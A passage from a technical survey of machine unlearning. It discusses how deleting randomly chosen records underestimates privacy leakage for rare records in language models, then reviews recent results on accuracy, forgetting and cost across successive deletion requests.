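### Rare records in language models

Tests that delete randomly chosen records can also miss the people most at risk. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a collection of Enron employees' emails. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while Allentown's, 484, appears once, so a random sample of the emails will almost never include 484.

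To isolate the effect of the area code 484, Wei and colleagues trained one model with a set of random emails and another with copies that differed only in having that area code. They then deleted these emails from each model and compared both models with the same retrained model, which was trained on neither version. They measured leakage as the relative increase in an attack's AUC compared with retraining. If the AUC is 0.50 after retraining and 0.55 after unlearning, the leakage is 0.1.

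They repeated this kind of test with six unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two language models. In most cases the rare records leaked at least 20% more than the random ones. Langevin unlearning, the only method that used noise, balanced privacy and usefulness better than noiseless methods such as gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted records. This is encouraging, but a comparison with only one noisy method can't show that the noise was the reason. The gap between random and rare records also helps explain why certificates require so much noise, since they have to protect the most unusual record as well as the typical one.

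### Several requests in a row

Tests of successive deletions in networks are recent and short, and most concern methods other than perturbed gradient descent. They show that errors can build up in different ways. *UnAct* (2026) presents a method that edits a network without gradients, and tests it on five requests that each delete a whole class. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on CIFAR-100 but did not fall on CIFAR-10.

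SSD, a rival method that weakens the parameters most important for the deleted data, kept its accuracy at 77.1% on CIFAR-100. But in another test, by the fifth request the network correctly classified more than half of the images from the classes it was supposed to have forgotten. Measuring only accuracy on the remaining data would not have revealed this.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes deleting 400 question-and-answer pairs from a language model in five rounds of 80. It warns that errors too small to matter in one round could accumulate over several. With its proposed method, the model's answers to the deleted questions overlapped with the original answers about as much as a retrained model's did in every round, and its answers to the remaining questions stayed reasonably good.

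*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) covers eight requests, each deleting 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The method estimates the target distributions for its updates in advance and reuses them for every request. The faster of its two versions took 461 seconds in total, compared with 9,854 seconds for retraining after every request. Its accuracy score, where 1 means the same accuracy as retraining, was still near 0.965 after the eighth request. The slower version trains extra networks to estimate the distributions, and after eight requests it had still taken longer in total than repeated retraining.

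Eight requests are too few to show how the computation or the error grows. The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.1 and the square root of 8 is 2.8, so logarithmic and polynomial growth would look much the same.
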